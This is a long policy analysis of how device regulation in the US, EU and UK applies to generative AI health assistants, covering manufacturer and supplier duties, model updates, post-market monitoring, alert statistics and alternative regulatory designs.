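Device law places most duties on one company, the manufacturer, and expects it to control its suppliers. This suits parts such as batteries, which stay the same after the manufacturer tests them, but a language model running on its developer's servers may change.

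### Who the manufacturer is

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer is the company that makes a device, or has someone else design or make it, and markets it under its own name. The UK test is similar. The US quality regulation covers companies that design, make or assemble a finished device. The app company is the manufacturer of configuration C under all three tests, even if it only added instructions, a library of leaflets and a screen design to a model it rents.

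The clinic normally has no manufacturer's duties, but in the EU it can take them on by changing what the device is for. If the app company offers the app to adults with type 2 diabetes and the clinic also promotes it to pregnant women with diabetes, the clinic may have the manufacturer's obligations for that use.

The model developer resembles a component supplier. The US definition of a device includes components, but the quality regulation does not apply to companies that make only components. The device manufacturer has to control these suppliers instead. Since February 2026 the regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device companies. Under that standard, a manufacturer should, where applicable, have its supplier's written agreement to give notice before making significant changes. A start-up that signs up online for a model on the developer's standard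 terms is unlikely to have such an agreement.

Covington reads the FDA's August discussion paper as clear that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, even when a third party supplies the model. According to Hall Render, the manufacturer may be unable to see how the developer trained and tested the model, or when it changes. The manufacturer therefore often knows less about the model than the developer does, but it is still sensible to give the manufacturer this duty. Only the manufacturer knows which patients will use the device and what instructions the device gives the model, and a developer cannot test for thousands of products it has never seen.

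In configurations A and B, one company trains the model and runs the assistant. If B is a device, that company is its manufacturer and cannot shift responsibility to a model supplier. But the same problem can arise between its departments, because engineers who retrain the model to write better code may also change how it explains blood test results.

### Separating the medical functions

Section 520(o)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products that combine device functions with other functions. The FDA may not regulate the other functions as devices, but when it reviews the device function, it may assess how the other functions affect it. FDA policy treats each distinct purpose of a product as a function, so a program that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions.

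The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to apply this function-by-function test before placing anything on its risk grid. In the Chamber's view, neither the use of generative AI nor a clinical setting should determine a function's status on its own.

For configuration B, this would let the FDA review the explanation of blood tests but not the recipes or spreadsheets. The objection that device law would cover the whole assistant is therefore weak in the US, at least in theory.

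This is difficult in practice because these functions share a model and often a memory. A user might mention in a chat about recipes that they stopped taking metformin because it made them sick. If the health mode retrieves this from memory, the recipe chat has supplied clinical information to the device function, and the FDA could ask how reliably it does so.

A company could make the separation real by giving the health mode its own fixed copy of the model, its own instructions and no access to general chats. But most health conversations may still happen outside that mode, as OpenAI found with its separate health space.

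### A confidential file on the model

One FDA idea for addressing the knowledge gap comes from drug regulation. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) explains that a drug master file lets a company submit confidential information to the FDA outside any marketing application. The company can then authorise others to refer to the file in their own applications. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, gave MedTech Dive the example of a gel capsule manufacturer that wants to keep its ingredients secret from the drug companies it supplies, although the FDA needs to know them.

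The August paper proposes a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" on the same pattern. Hall Render lists what it might hold:

- the model's architecture, and where its training data came from
- the uses the developer supports, and known limitations and failures
- results on health benchmarks, including results for subgroups of patients
- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available

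Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, as *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) pointed out. Each device company would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The main benefit is less repetition, because if 20 companies build devices on one model, FDA reviewers could read one file instead of 20 partial accounts.

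The file would help the app company less, because the company could refer to it but not read it. The FDA's reviewers might learn that the model handles unit conversions badly, while the company designing the tests for a diabetes app would not. A commitment to announce updates would help the company directly, but only if the developer made the commitment to its customers as well as to the FDA.

Developers may not bother to file. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose", in a passage that Innolitics quotes. A capsule manufacturer sells to drug companies, so it sells more capsules if its file helps those companies get approval. Device companies, by contrast, are probably a small share of a large model developer's customers. To win their business, the developer would have to describe its training data, list its model's medical failures and restrict its freedom to update the model.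 Some developers also run health products that compete with their customers' apps.

Innolitics reports that when it asked the FDA in 2024 about a model that served as a component of another company's device, staff suggested the master file programme. Innolitics thinks a file could become a selling point, which is plausible for a smaller developer that specialises in medicine. The largest developers would need a stronger push, such as the FDA asking for more testing of any device whose model has no file.

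### When the developer changes the model

According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering a range of controls for changes to generative devices. The lightest would only require the manufacturer to document the change in its own quality records, and the strictest would require FDA authorisation first. Predetermined change control plans, like the one in UpDoc's clearance, would fall in between. Crowell & Moring advises companies to start on the plan during product design because they have to file it with the application. Covington notes that the first such plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

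A plan suits changes the company can describe in advance, and Hall Render doubts that companies can fully do this for generative products. An app company does not know what next year's model will be like, but it can describe the tests any new model must pass. Innolitics' founder described such plans to the FDA's advisers as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". A workable plan for configuration C might allow a newer version from the same developer if that version passes every test the original passed, with the same pass marks, before any patient uses it.

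The old tests cover only what the old product could do. If the new version can interpret photographs and the old one couldn't, patients may start sending pictures of foot ulcers, which the plan would have no tests for. The plan should therefore exclude updates that let the app do something new, or require the company to keep the new ability switched off.

It is also unclear which products these ideas would reach first. Months after the FDA cleared UpDoc, whose maker advertises its use of a language model, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI-enabled device. The FDA apparently does not count a product as generative merely because a language model handles the conversation.

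None of this helps if the developer changes the model without telling anyone. Lenz explains that under the quality regulation a design change triggers new verification after release, but a generative device may drift without a distinct change. A company can't test an update before release, as its plan requires, if the update has already reached patients.

The usual technical answer is version pinning, in which the developer keeps a dated version of the model available and the app keeps using it. Innolitics tells companies to negotiate now for version pinning and notice of changes. Hall Render's list of contract terms also includes audit rights, help after incidents and plans in case the service becomes unavailable.

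Pinning a model version gives the app company time to prepare for a change, but developers eventually retire old versions. Suppose the developer gives 60 days' notice, the app company needs 30 days to test the replacement, and the change requires a new 510(k). UpDoc's clearance took 85 days. At that speed the app company would need 115 days, so patients who depend on the app for insulin advice would be without it for 55 days. The company could avoid the gap with a change control plan that covers the replacement, or with a contract that guarantees longer notice.

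### Two laws at once in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk, alongside the device rules. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment. Rule 11 puts most health software in class IIa or above, which requires that assessment, so configuration C would be high-risk. The device manufacturer would be its "provider", the company that carries most of the Act's duties, including managing data quality, keeping logs and designing for human oversight. A notified body would check these in the same procedure as the device requirements.

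The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU product laws cover, including medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the Act's own list of high-risk uses. That list includes triaging emergency patients, so a health assistant that a hospital used for this purpose could face the earlier deadline.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer must give companies that build on its model documentation about what the model can and cannot do, and keep it up to date. Unlike the FDA's master file, this documentation is compulsory and the app company can read it. But the duty concerns the model in general, and does not require the developer to test the model on diabetes questions or warn customers before an update.

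Article 25 applies when someone gives an existing AI system a high-risk purpose. If the app company took a finished general assistant and offered it for adjusting diabetes treatment, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The assistant's original maker would stop being the provider of that version. It would still have to give the app company information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

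Under that exception, a developer that forbids medical use in its terms of use doesn't have to help the app company under this provision. A developer that says nothing about medical use must give substantial help, but its silence alone doesn't make it the provider of the clinic's product. It would become the provider only if its own materials gave the system a high-risk purpose, much as a manufacturer's materials define a device's purpose.

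Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. This is probably the Act's most useful provision for app companies, but it is in the part that has been postponed. The Commission's December 2025 proposal for device law would go further and take medical devices out of most of the Act's high-risk regime. Unless device law gained a similar clause, the app company would have to rely on whatever contract it could negotiate.

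### Shared responsibility in the UK

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommends that healthcare providers, professionals, regulators and other organisations have distinct duties alongside the manufacturer's, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should set out each party's risk controls and regulatory commitments. The aim is that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

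The Commission also concluded that the current framework makes it difficult to update AI models regularly, although they need regular updates to stay safe. It wants the MHRA to create a way of authorising planned changes in advance, similar to the American plans.

A contract between the clinic and the app company does not bind the model developer, so configuration C would also need a matching contract between the app company and the developer. If the app company promises the clinic 30 days' notice of any change to the model, it should first get the developer to promise at least as much notice, because otherwise it cannot keep its own promise.

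### One silent update in the clinic's app

Suppose the developer retrains its model to sound warmer and releases the new version under the old name. The app company requires its assistant to start by telling any patient who reports a glucose reading below 70 mg/dL to take fast-acting sugar. After the update, although the app company has changed nothing, a patient who types "62, feeling shaky" gets a sympathetic question about dinner, and the advice about sugar comes only in the next reply.

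The table shows how the duties fall.

| | App company | Model developer | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Must repeat its tests and judge whether the change could affect safety | Has no device-law duty to test on diabetes | Can check the app in its own setting |
| Notify | Tells the clinic, and the regulator if it corrects the app to reduce a health risk | Owes whatever its contracts require; in the EU, must also keep its documentation current | Tells patients, and reports problems to the app company |
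| Stop | Must withdraw the function or return to a safe version | Decides whether the earlier version is still available | Can stop offering the app |

The app company has to act first, but it can learn of a change to the model only through notice from the developer, its own repeated tests or a complaint. In the US, it may have distributed a significantly changed device without the necessary clearance before it knew of the change. Its best defence would be evidence that it had controlled its supplier properly, by pinning the model version and requiring the developer to notify it of changes.

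The update also shows how a developer's improvement to its model can cause a defect in another company's product. A warmer tone may well please most of the developer's customers, and it would score better on the developer's own tests. Only a test written for low blood sugar would detect that the advice now arrives one message late.

Stopping is harder if the developer has withdrawn the old version. The app company should keep a fallback that needs no model, such as a fixed screen that responds to any reading below 70 with instructions approved by the clinic's doctors. This rule is simple and important enough that the company had little reason to leave it to a language model in the first place.

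### Who answers for the harm

Device law identifies the company that should have tested the app. If the patient with the low reading loses consciousness and falls, courts decide who pays, mainly under negligence and defective-product law. The two questions get mixed up in the current American dispute.

Vaidya (2026) reported that groups representing healthcare providers had used the FDA's comment period to ask that technology companies bear responsibility for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Hospitals were already moving in this direction in December 2025, when the American Hospital Association asked the FDA for standards under which vendors and developers would measure how AI devices perform after hospitals start using them (AHA, 2025).

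Doctors object to the phrase "clinician in the loop", which describes a doctor checking the software's output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop* that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In their example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Agreeing with the tool may lead to a needless biopsy. Disagreeing means writing a justification and taking the blame if the tool was right, so the doctor has a strong incentive to go along with the tool, despite being able in theory to overrule it.

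The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include model developers, wants the FDA's risk assessment to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. Effective review does reduce risk. But the more credit a manufacturer gets for a doctor's review, the more safety depends on it, and the study of 46 doctors who accepted some of a model's mistakes suggests that such review is not reliable enough to support the Chamber's argument.

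Provider groups also have an interest in the outcome, and manufacturers don't control every cause of harm. The clinic decides which patients get the app, whether anyone reads its alerts at night and whether staff have time to follow them up. In MedTech Dive, Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, said roughly that vendors should supply products that keep working, which in Owens's experience is "not always happening", and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

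"Developers" here can mean the model developer or the app company. The app company is the manufacturer, and existing law already requires it to do most of what the provider groups demand. The model developer's share is still unclear, but a new EU Product Liability Directive will settle part of it for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the manufacturer of a defective component as well as the manufacturer of the whole device. It also covers defects caused by software updates under the manufacturer's control. A patient in Germany could therefore have a claim against the model developer over the warmer tone, though the developer would argue that nothing was wrong with its model and that the app company should not have used it for emergencies.

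In configuration C, blaming a doctor makes little sense, because no doctor sees the reply before the patient does. The provider groups have the most to lose from the doctors' version of C, which gives a clinician a list of possible next steps. If that version qualifies for the US decision-support exclusion, it is not a device, so the company has none of a manufacturer's duties under device law. Stricter FDA device rules would then not help the doctor who relies on the list.

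## Monitoring an assistant after release

The clinic patient who typed "62, feeling shaky" and got a question about dinner might eat something, recover and never mention it. The app company, the clinic and the regulator would never learn of the dangerous reply. Post-market surveillance is meant to find such failures, but much of it starts only when somebody notices that a device may have done harm and reports it.

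### Reporting systems for devices

In the US, the main rules are in 21 CFR Part 803. A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The limit drops to five working days when the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals and nursing homes have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Reporting is voluntary for doctors' offices and patients.

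The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Nobody can work out from MAUDE how often a device fails, because many events go unreported and the database does not show how many people use each device.

Articles 83 to 92 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation require manufacturers to look for problems with their devices as well as report them. A manufacturer needs a written plan for collecting data on its device in use. It must also write a periodic safety report at least every two years for a class IIa device and at least every year for higher classes. It has 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died or unexpectedly become seriously ill, and two if there is a serious threat to public health. Article 88 also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. This requirement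 probably suits a language model best, since a fault may first appear as a slightly higher rate of poor answers.

Great Britain has had its own surveillance regulations since 16 June 2025, with the same deadlines as the EU for reporting serious incidents. Anyone can also report a problem with a device through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which is better known for collecting reports of medicines' side effects.

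Configuration C, the diabetes clinic's app, comes under all of these rules. Under Part 803, a malfunction is a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The app company required in writing that the app first tell any patient with a reading below 70 mg/dL about fast-acting sugar, so giving this advice one message late is clearly a malfunction. Without that requirement, the company could argue that the reply was within the normal variation of a chatbot.

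### What the reports miss

Incident reporting works best when a device fails visibly. When an infusion pump stops, a nurse can notice and write down the serial number. A wrongly reassuring reply from an AI assistant looks the same as a correct one, and the only record of it may be a conversation on the patient's phone.

In late 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices in real use. MedTech Dive reported that the American Hospital Association wanted the agency to add AI-specific risks to its adverse-event reports. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' group, listed harms that rarely appear in reports: extra visits and tests, confusion about why a care plan has changed, and distress when a device contradicts what patients know about their own bodies. In the UK, a public body asked the National Commission for surveillance that covers false negatives and near-misses.

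The reporting duty also gives companies a reason not to look for adverse events. The US deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an event, so companies that read conversations will learn of more events and have much worse records in MAUDE than companies that read none.

### Harm from products outside the system

These duties apply only to devices. The MHRA workshop report notes this for the UK, and delegates at the workshop liked the idea of a wider mechanism, which doesn't exist yet, to make non-device products in healthcare more visible.

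Dexcom makes over-the-counter glucose sensors, and in 2024 it added a generative AI feature that gives users wellness recommendations based on their own data. According to MedTech Dive, Dexcom said the feature did not need an FDA submission. If the sensor gives a wrong reading and somebody is seriously hurt, Dexcom must report it, but the company could argue that it has nothing to report if the reading was right and the recommendation was wrong.

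For configuration A, the general chat, information about harm therefore arrives by chance. Suppose a man types in his HbA1c of 6.8%, mentions his sister's leftover gliclazide (a diabetes drug that can lower blood sugar too far), gets a dose from the assistant and collapses. His doctors might publish a case report, but only if they think to ask about chatbots and he is willing to tell them. With the transcript, they could show that the assistant recommended the dose and that he took it; otherwise they would have to rely on his memory. Repeating his question might not reproduce the answer, because the model may have changed and can answer the same words differently. A single case can show that a kind of harm is possible, which is valuable when a company has denied it, but it can't show how often it happens.

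A lawsuit can reveal more of a company's internal records. Families have sued AI companies after suicides that followed long conversations with a chatbot, and an American court can order a company to hand over transcripts, safety tests and internal messages. That may be the only way for an outsider to learn what the company knew. But a complaint contains allegations, a settlement can keep the documents private, and few people sue over a diagnosis that came a month late. Lawsuits therefore leave out most of the less serious harms.

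Companies' own counts have the opposite weakness. OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide covers an enormous number of conversations and indicates how many people are at risk, but it provides very little information about what the product did to them. Some may have called a crisis line because the assistant suggested it, and others may have received a dangerous response. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University gave the FDA's advisers a figure with the same limit, citing a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models reported using them for mental health.

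Independent tests, like the one in which ChatGPT Health mishandled an asthma attack, show how the product responds. They can estimate a failure rate for the researchers' own scenarios, but nobody knows how common those scenarios are among real users. Linking real users' conversations to their health outcomes requires data on both, which only the company could collect together.

### Monitoring the health mode

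The company behind configuration B could monitor its health mode after release whether or not B is a device. Innolitics describes three options in the FDA's August discussion paper: repeating the pre-release benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift. The FDA also asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring.

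Clinician review finds ordinary mistakes. Suppose 2% of B's explanations of blood tests contain a significant error and clinicians read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a week. They would find about 20 errors a week, enough to see what kind of mistakes the assistant makes. It is much harder to tell whether the error rate is rising. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, the clinicians would need about 3,800 conversations from before the change and as many from after it. At 1,000 a week, the company would take nearly a month to notice that errors had risen by half. Detecting a doubling to 4% would take only about 1,100 conversations from each period.

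Repeated benchmarks detect changes faster. In 2024 Innolitics' founder proposed to the FDA that a company could generate test data resembling each site's patients, label the data automatically and compare the device's outputs with the labels every night. This would probably detect an unannounced model update by the next morning, if the update affected anything in the test. The company would need to set the alarm threshold carefully, because a nightly test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

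A benchmark can't detect a change in what users ask. If a newspaper runs a story about a new weight-loss drug, thousands of people may ask about combining it with their diabetes tablets, but the benchmark score will stay the same. The company should therefore also track what people ask about and how the assistant replies, including the share of replies that name a drug or give a dose. Even an assistant with a "locked" model, which doesn't change on its own, needs this monitoring because users' questions and medical advice keep changing. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested to the FDA that locked models may not need monitoring after release. That argument is weak for an assistant, though it may be reasonable for software that reads one type of scan.

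A supervising model could read every conversation, which no team of clinicians could do, but it may make the same mistakes as the assistant. For example, a supervising model that reasoned about asthma the way ChatGPT Health did would approve the same mistaken reply. Clinicians should therefore read some of the conversations the supervising model has passed, and the company should not choose a supervising model built on the same foundation model as the assistant.

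### The arithmetic of alerts

The most important job for automatic monitoring is to find rare, dangerous conversations, such as those in which somebody describes ketoacidosis or plans suicide. Suppose 100 of B's 100,000 weekly conversations (0.1%) are of this kind. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 90% of the dangerous conversations and correctly ignores 99% of the others.

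| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are right, which is about 8%. In general, for sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *p*, the share of correct alerts is:

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

Here that is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.083. Harmless conversations are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the dangerous ones, even though the detector looks accurate.

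An 8% hit rate is still useful if a person checks the alerts. At two minutes each, 1,089 alerts take about 36 hours a week, which one or two nurses could manage. The nurses would read about 12 conversations for each dangerous one, and the company would have to make sure that they didn't start to skim. Acting on every alert automatically would be much riskier. If the assistant told all 1,089 people to go to an emergency department, about 999 of them wouldn't need to. Such errors are a good example of why the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to count harm from sending people to care they don't need as well as from failing to send them to care they do.

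For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.91%. The company could also run a second detector on the alerts. If the second detector were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would cut the false alarms from 999 to about 10. But it would also discard 9 of the 90 real cases, raising the number of missed dangerous conversations from 10 to 19. In practice the two detectors' mistakes would overlap, so the improvement would be smaller.

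The same arithmetic applies to companies' published counts. A company that simply counted this detector's alerts would report 1,089 dangerous conversations when there were 100. It could correct for this with a standard formula:

true share = (flagged share + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%, which is right. But the result depends heavily on knowing the specificity. If the company assumes 99% but the true figure is 99.1%, the detector will flag about 989 conversations, and the formula will give a share slightly below zero. So a count of conversations about suicide means little unless the company also publishes how it defined them, how often its detector is wrong and what people found when they checked.

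The ten missed conversations are the hardest to study because they are among 98,911 without an alert. Clinicians would have to read about 30,000 of these, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding even one. It would take less work to have doctors write realistic dangerous conversations, run them through the detector and count how many it misses, but this tests only the dangers the doctors think of.

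### Users and doctors as observers

A button for reporting a bad answer is easy to add, but it mostly collects complaints about refusals and mistakes that users can spot. It tends to miss people who have been wrongly reassured, because they are pleased with the answer. Delegates at the MHRA's workshop similarly said that lay users may not know which uses a company has validated its product for, and so may not notice when it goes beyond them. They suggested that clinicians outside the company, and the health system generally, could act as "smoke detectors". They also wanted companies to analyse outside signals such as customer reviews.

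A doctor in an emergency department sees what happened after the conversation, but the company does not. The doctor can report it only if there is somewhere to send the report and filling it in takes a minute or two. B could help by letting users share a conversation in a form that records the date and the model version, since a patient who says "ChatGPT told me" gives neither. The company can expect limited help from hospitals. The hospital association and the American College of Surgeons both told the FDA that monitoring should be the manufacturers' job, and the association added that some rural hospitals may not have the staff for it. Those comments were about devices that hospitals had chosen to buy, and hospitals are unlikely to volunteer for more work on a chatbot that patients use at home.

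B could also follow up with its users. If the assistant tells someone to seek urgent care, it could ask the next day whether they went and what the doctor found. For users who have connected their medical records, B could look for hospital admissions within a few days of a conversation. That would be better evidence than any transcript, but it would also be the most intrusive form of monitoring in this section.

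### How much the company may read

Anyone who monitors a health assistant has to read what people tell it about their health. Removing names helps, but a conversation that mentions a rare disease, a small town and a daughter's school can still identify a family. Many conversations are also about other people, who have not consented. In the EU and the UK, health data has special legal protection, so a company needs the user's explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use it.

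If a company asks for consent, people with the most sensitive questions may be the most likely to refuse, so the sample would under-represent the conversations that worry a regulator. Those people might also move to the general chat, where nobody monitors health conversations in the same way. A Microsoft study of Copilot avoided some of these problems by having an automated system read the conversations. This is good enough for counting topics, but it would not show whether an explanation of somebody's kidney results was right.

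A reasonable compromise for B would be to run automatic detectors on every conversation, show reviewers only the alerts and a random sample, and hide identifying details unless someone appears to be in danger. B would have to decide in advance what reviewers should do when they find a user in danger. It would also need a rule for deleted conversations, since a user's right to delete a chat can conflict with the need to investigate a serious incident that began with it. The privacy notice should explain all of this plainly. B may lose some users as a result, but without the notice it would be reading people's medical conversations under a general clause about improving its services.

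### Less evidence before release, more after

If monitoring works, a regulator might need less proof before a product goes on sale. In its August paper, the FDA asked whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for greater reliance on monitoring. Covington took this as a sign that the agency may be open to moving some of the work to after release. The TEMPO pilot already does this on a small scale, with companies like Limbic collecting data on devices the FDA has not yet authorised.

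The strongest supporter among the published responses is probably Innolitics' founder, who called monitoring after release the paper's most important idea. The founder argues that a study before release tests one version of the model on one group of people, and is out of date by the time the product goes on sale. It also costs money before the company has any revenue, which can bankrupt a small one. Monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted, and a serious manufacturer would do it anyway. Innolitics sells this kind of work, but the argument is a good one for language models in particular, because no list of test questions will cover everything people type into a health assistant.

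Lenz, who advises device companies, doubts that the FDA will do it. The agency's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the device centre has been reluctant to do so. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers current standards too loose and welcomed the focus on monitoring, but did not propose reducing testing before release. Kayla Cristales of the law firm Haynes Boone expected the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates on their own products.

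In comments to the FDA in 2025, device-industry groups opposed universal monitoring requirements. AdvaMed, the largest, argued that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance and that duplicate requirements could harm patients and innovation. CTA, a trade association for technology companies, said there were few established protocols for who should monitor generative AI in healthcare and how, but it also asked the FDA to avoid burdensome mandates. If companies get lighter testing before release and then persuade the FDA to keep monitoring flexible, the public will lose one safeguard without gaining the other. Monitoring should therefore be an enforceable condition of sale, with dates, thresholds and an agreed point at which the company withdraws the function.

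The FDA may lack the power to set such conditions. Its paper left the question open, and Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may need new authority, while those on design and testing before release appear to fit its existing authority. The quality rules may also need changing, since they require new checks after release only when the design changes.

The federal device statute lists post-market surveillance among the special controls the FDA can set for a class II device, so the agency could probably write monitoring into the conditions for a new type of assistant. For premarket approvals, the statute also requires the FDA to consider whether controls after release can reduce the effectiveness data it needs beforehand. That provision does not mention safety, which is the main uncertainty for a health assistant, so it would be of little help to a company that wanted to skip testing on emergencies.

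Another practical problem is that how quickly a company learns about dangerous failures after release depends on how many people use the product. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous reply in one conversation in 10,000. In the clinic app, with 2,000 conversations a week, this would happen about once every five weeks, and the company could take most of a year to see a pattern. In a health mode with a million conversations a week, it would happen 100 times a week, and a good monitoring team might see the pattern within days. But if the company took four weeks to confirm and fix the fault, about 400 people would have received a dangerous reply. The UK could limit this by authorising products in stages, as its Commission proposes.

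Trading testing before release for monitoring afterwards makes sense where failures are visible, do little immediate harm and are easy to correct. If an assistant badly explains a slightly low vitamin D result, a reviewer can find the mistake a week later with little harm to the user. The trade makes much less sense for insulin doses and missed emergencies, where the harm can be permanent and failures are hard to find through alerts. In those cases, the company should have to test before release and monitor afterwards.

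None of this gives the company behind B a reason to seek authorisation. As long as it maintains that its health mode isn't a device, it needs no evidence before release and has no surveillance duties afterwards, so the FDA would be offering to relax requirements that don't apply to the company.

### Continuous monitoring in the UK

The UK has gone further towards making monitoring a general expectation. MHRA (2026) summarised 761 responses to the National Commission's call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026, and found broad agreement that one-off approvals can't adequately assess the performance and risk of AI systems. An industry organisation wrote that surveillance "must move from reactive incident reporting to a proactive, lifecycle model". This differs noticeably from AdvaMed's position, but the respondents chose to take part and the summary doesn't show how many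 companies agreed.

The Commission's final recommendations followed in September. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use throughout their working lives, and stronger enforcement powers for the agency. The public should also be able to search for a device's safety information, including adverse incidents. The model for this is the MHRA's interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which show the suspected side effects reported for each medicine.

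Public incident data would help a clinic choose between two diabetes apps, but a list of incidents without user numbers makes a popular product look dangerous. It also penalises the company that looks hardest for problems, because that company will report more of them. The MHRA could reduce both effects by publishing, alongside the incidents, roughly how many people use each device and how the company monitors it.

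Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which provided research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale it now needs. Hospitals would have to find the staff, and some will probably buy the service from firms like Newton's Tree, which monitors AI in NHS hospitals. Its chief executive, Haris Shuaib, supported the recommendation and said performance can change once a system is in routine use. His company would gain from a monitoring requirement, but hospitals that do no monitoring of their own have little evidence to dispute his point.

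All of these proposals concern AI-enabled medical devices. If the search tool opens with only those devices in it, a patient could look up configuration C and read about its incidents. A search for the general chat in configuration A, which far more people ask about their health, would find nothing, and the patient could easily conclude that no incidents had occurred.

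## Choosing between device rules and the alternatives

The clinic app in configuration C already has a regulator. The general chat in configuration A probably has none, although far more people ask it about their health, and the company behind the health mode in configuration B can argue that its product has none either. A legislator or regulator who wanted to change this could use the existing device rules more aggressively, rewrite them, or create duties that apply whether or not a product is a device. The table compares six designs.

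| Design | Covers | Trigger | Main cost | Easiest way round it | Present law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | B, rarely A | Claims and design | Health modes may close or leave a market | Move the features into the general chat | Allows it |
| Judging outputs | A and B | Content of the replies | Nearly every assistant becomes a device | Vaguer replies | Needs changing |
| Licensing AI like doctors | Mostly products like C | Care decisions that no clinician reviews | Exams, supervised trials and a new agency | Claim only to inform | Disputed in the US |
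| Staged authorisation | B, if it is a device | The maker's application | Supervision at every stage | Never apply | Allows parts of it |
| Consumer and state law | Companies that make claims | Misleading claims, or an offer of therapy | Harm usually comes first | Make no claims | Already in force |
| Duties on health conversations | A, B and C | Health questions on a large service | Monitoring and loss of privacy | Refuse health questions | Mostly needs new law |

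### Enforcing the present test

Regulators could start without new law. The FDA, the MHRA and the EU's national authorities can ask a company that offers a health mode why the product isn't a medical device, and compare the answer with its advertising. A company that invites people to upload blood tests would then have to drop the invitation or apply for authorisation.

Some experts think the existing test covers much more than B. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) proposed a licensing system for AI in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, partly because general-purpose models already support diagnosis and treatment. According to Dattani's *From Software to Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar and Stern think the general-purpose models now in clinical use probably meet the definition of a device, although regulators largely leave them alone.

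The evidence of intent for A looks too thin to make it a device. Even if it were one, selling an unauthorised device is illegal in the US, so the FDA would have to order the most popular assistants off the market or announce that it would not enforce the rules. It would almost certainly choose not to enforce, and A's users would be no safer. The agency doesn't seem eager to regulate this area anyway. Covington pointed to a remark in the FDA's August discussion paper that "some or all" of the generative functions now appearing in healthcare may fall outside the focus of its device oversight.

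For B, enforcement would be useful but slow. The FDA sent WHOOP its warning letter about blood pressure readings in July 2025 and closed the case eleven months later, after loosening its own policy. A company could also respond by deleting the "Health" tab and letting the general chat accept the same laboratory reports. The model and its answers would stay the same, but the regulator would have less evidence of a medical purpose.

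The main weakness of this design is that it penalises the safer arrangement. A separate health mode is easier to test and monitor than a general chat, but a company that builds one gives the regulator most of the evidence needed to act against it. Strict enforcement would work better if companies had a realistic way to get authorised, and currently there is none for a product that explains any blood test to any adult.

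### Judging what the assistant does

Delegates at the MHRA's AI Airlock workshop wanted to judge a product by its functionality and risks. A regulator could do this by asking the assistant a fixed set of questions from fictional patients, each including personal details. If the assistant replied with a diagnosis or a treatment instruction, it would count as a medical device, regardless of any on-screen disclaimer.

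Almost every assistant would qualify, and so would a search engine that puts an AI summary above its results, so the regulator would need a threshold. If the law covered any product with more than a tenth of its conversations about health, ChatGPT would be almost exactly at that threshold, judging by the Rutgers panel. The health share in that panel peaked at about one in eight around dawn, so ChatGPT could be above the threshold then and below it at noon. A threshold based on the number of people asking health questions would be steadier and would fit the risk better.

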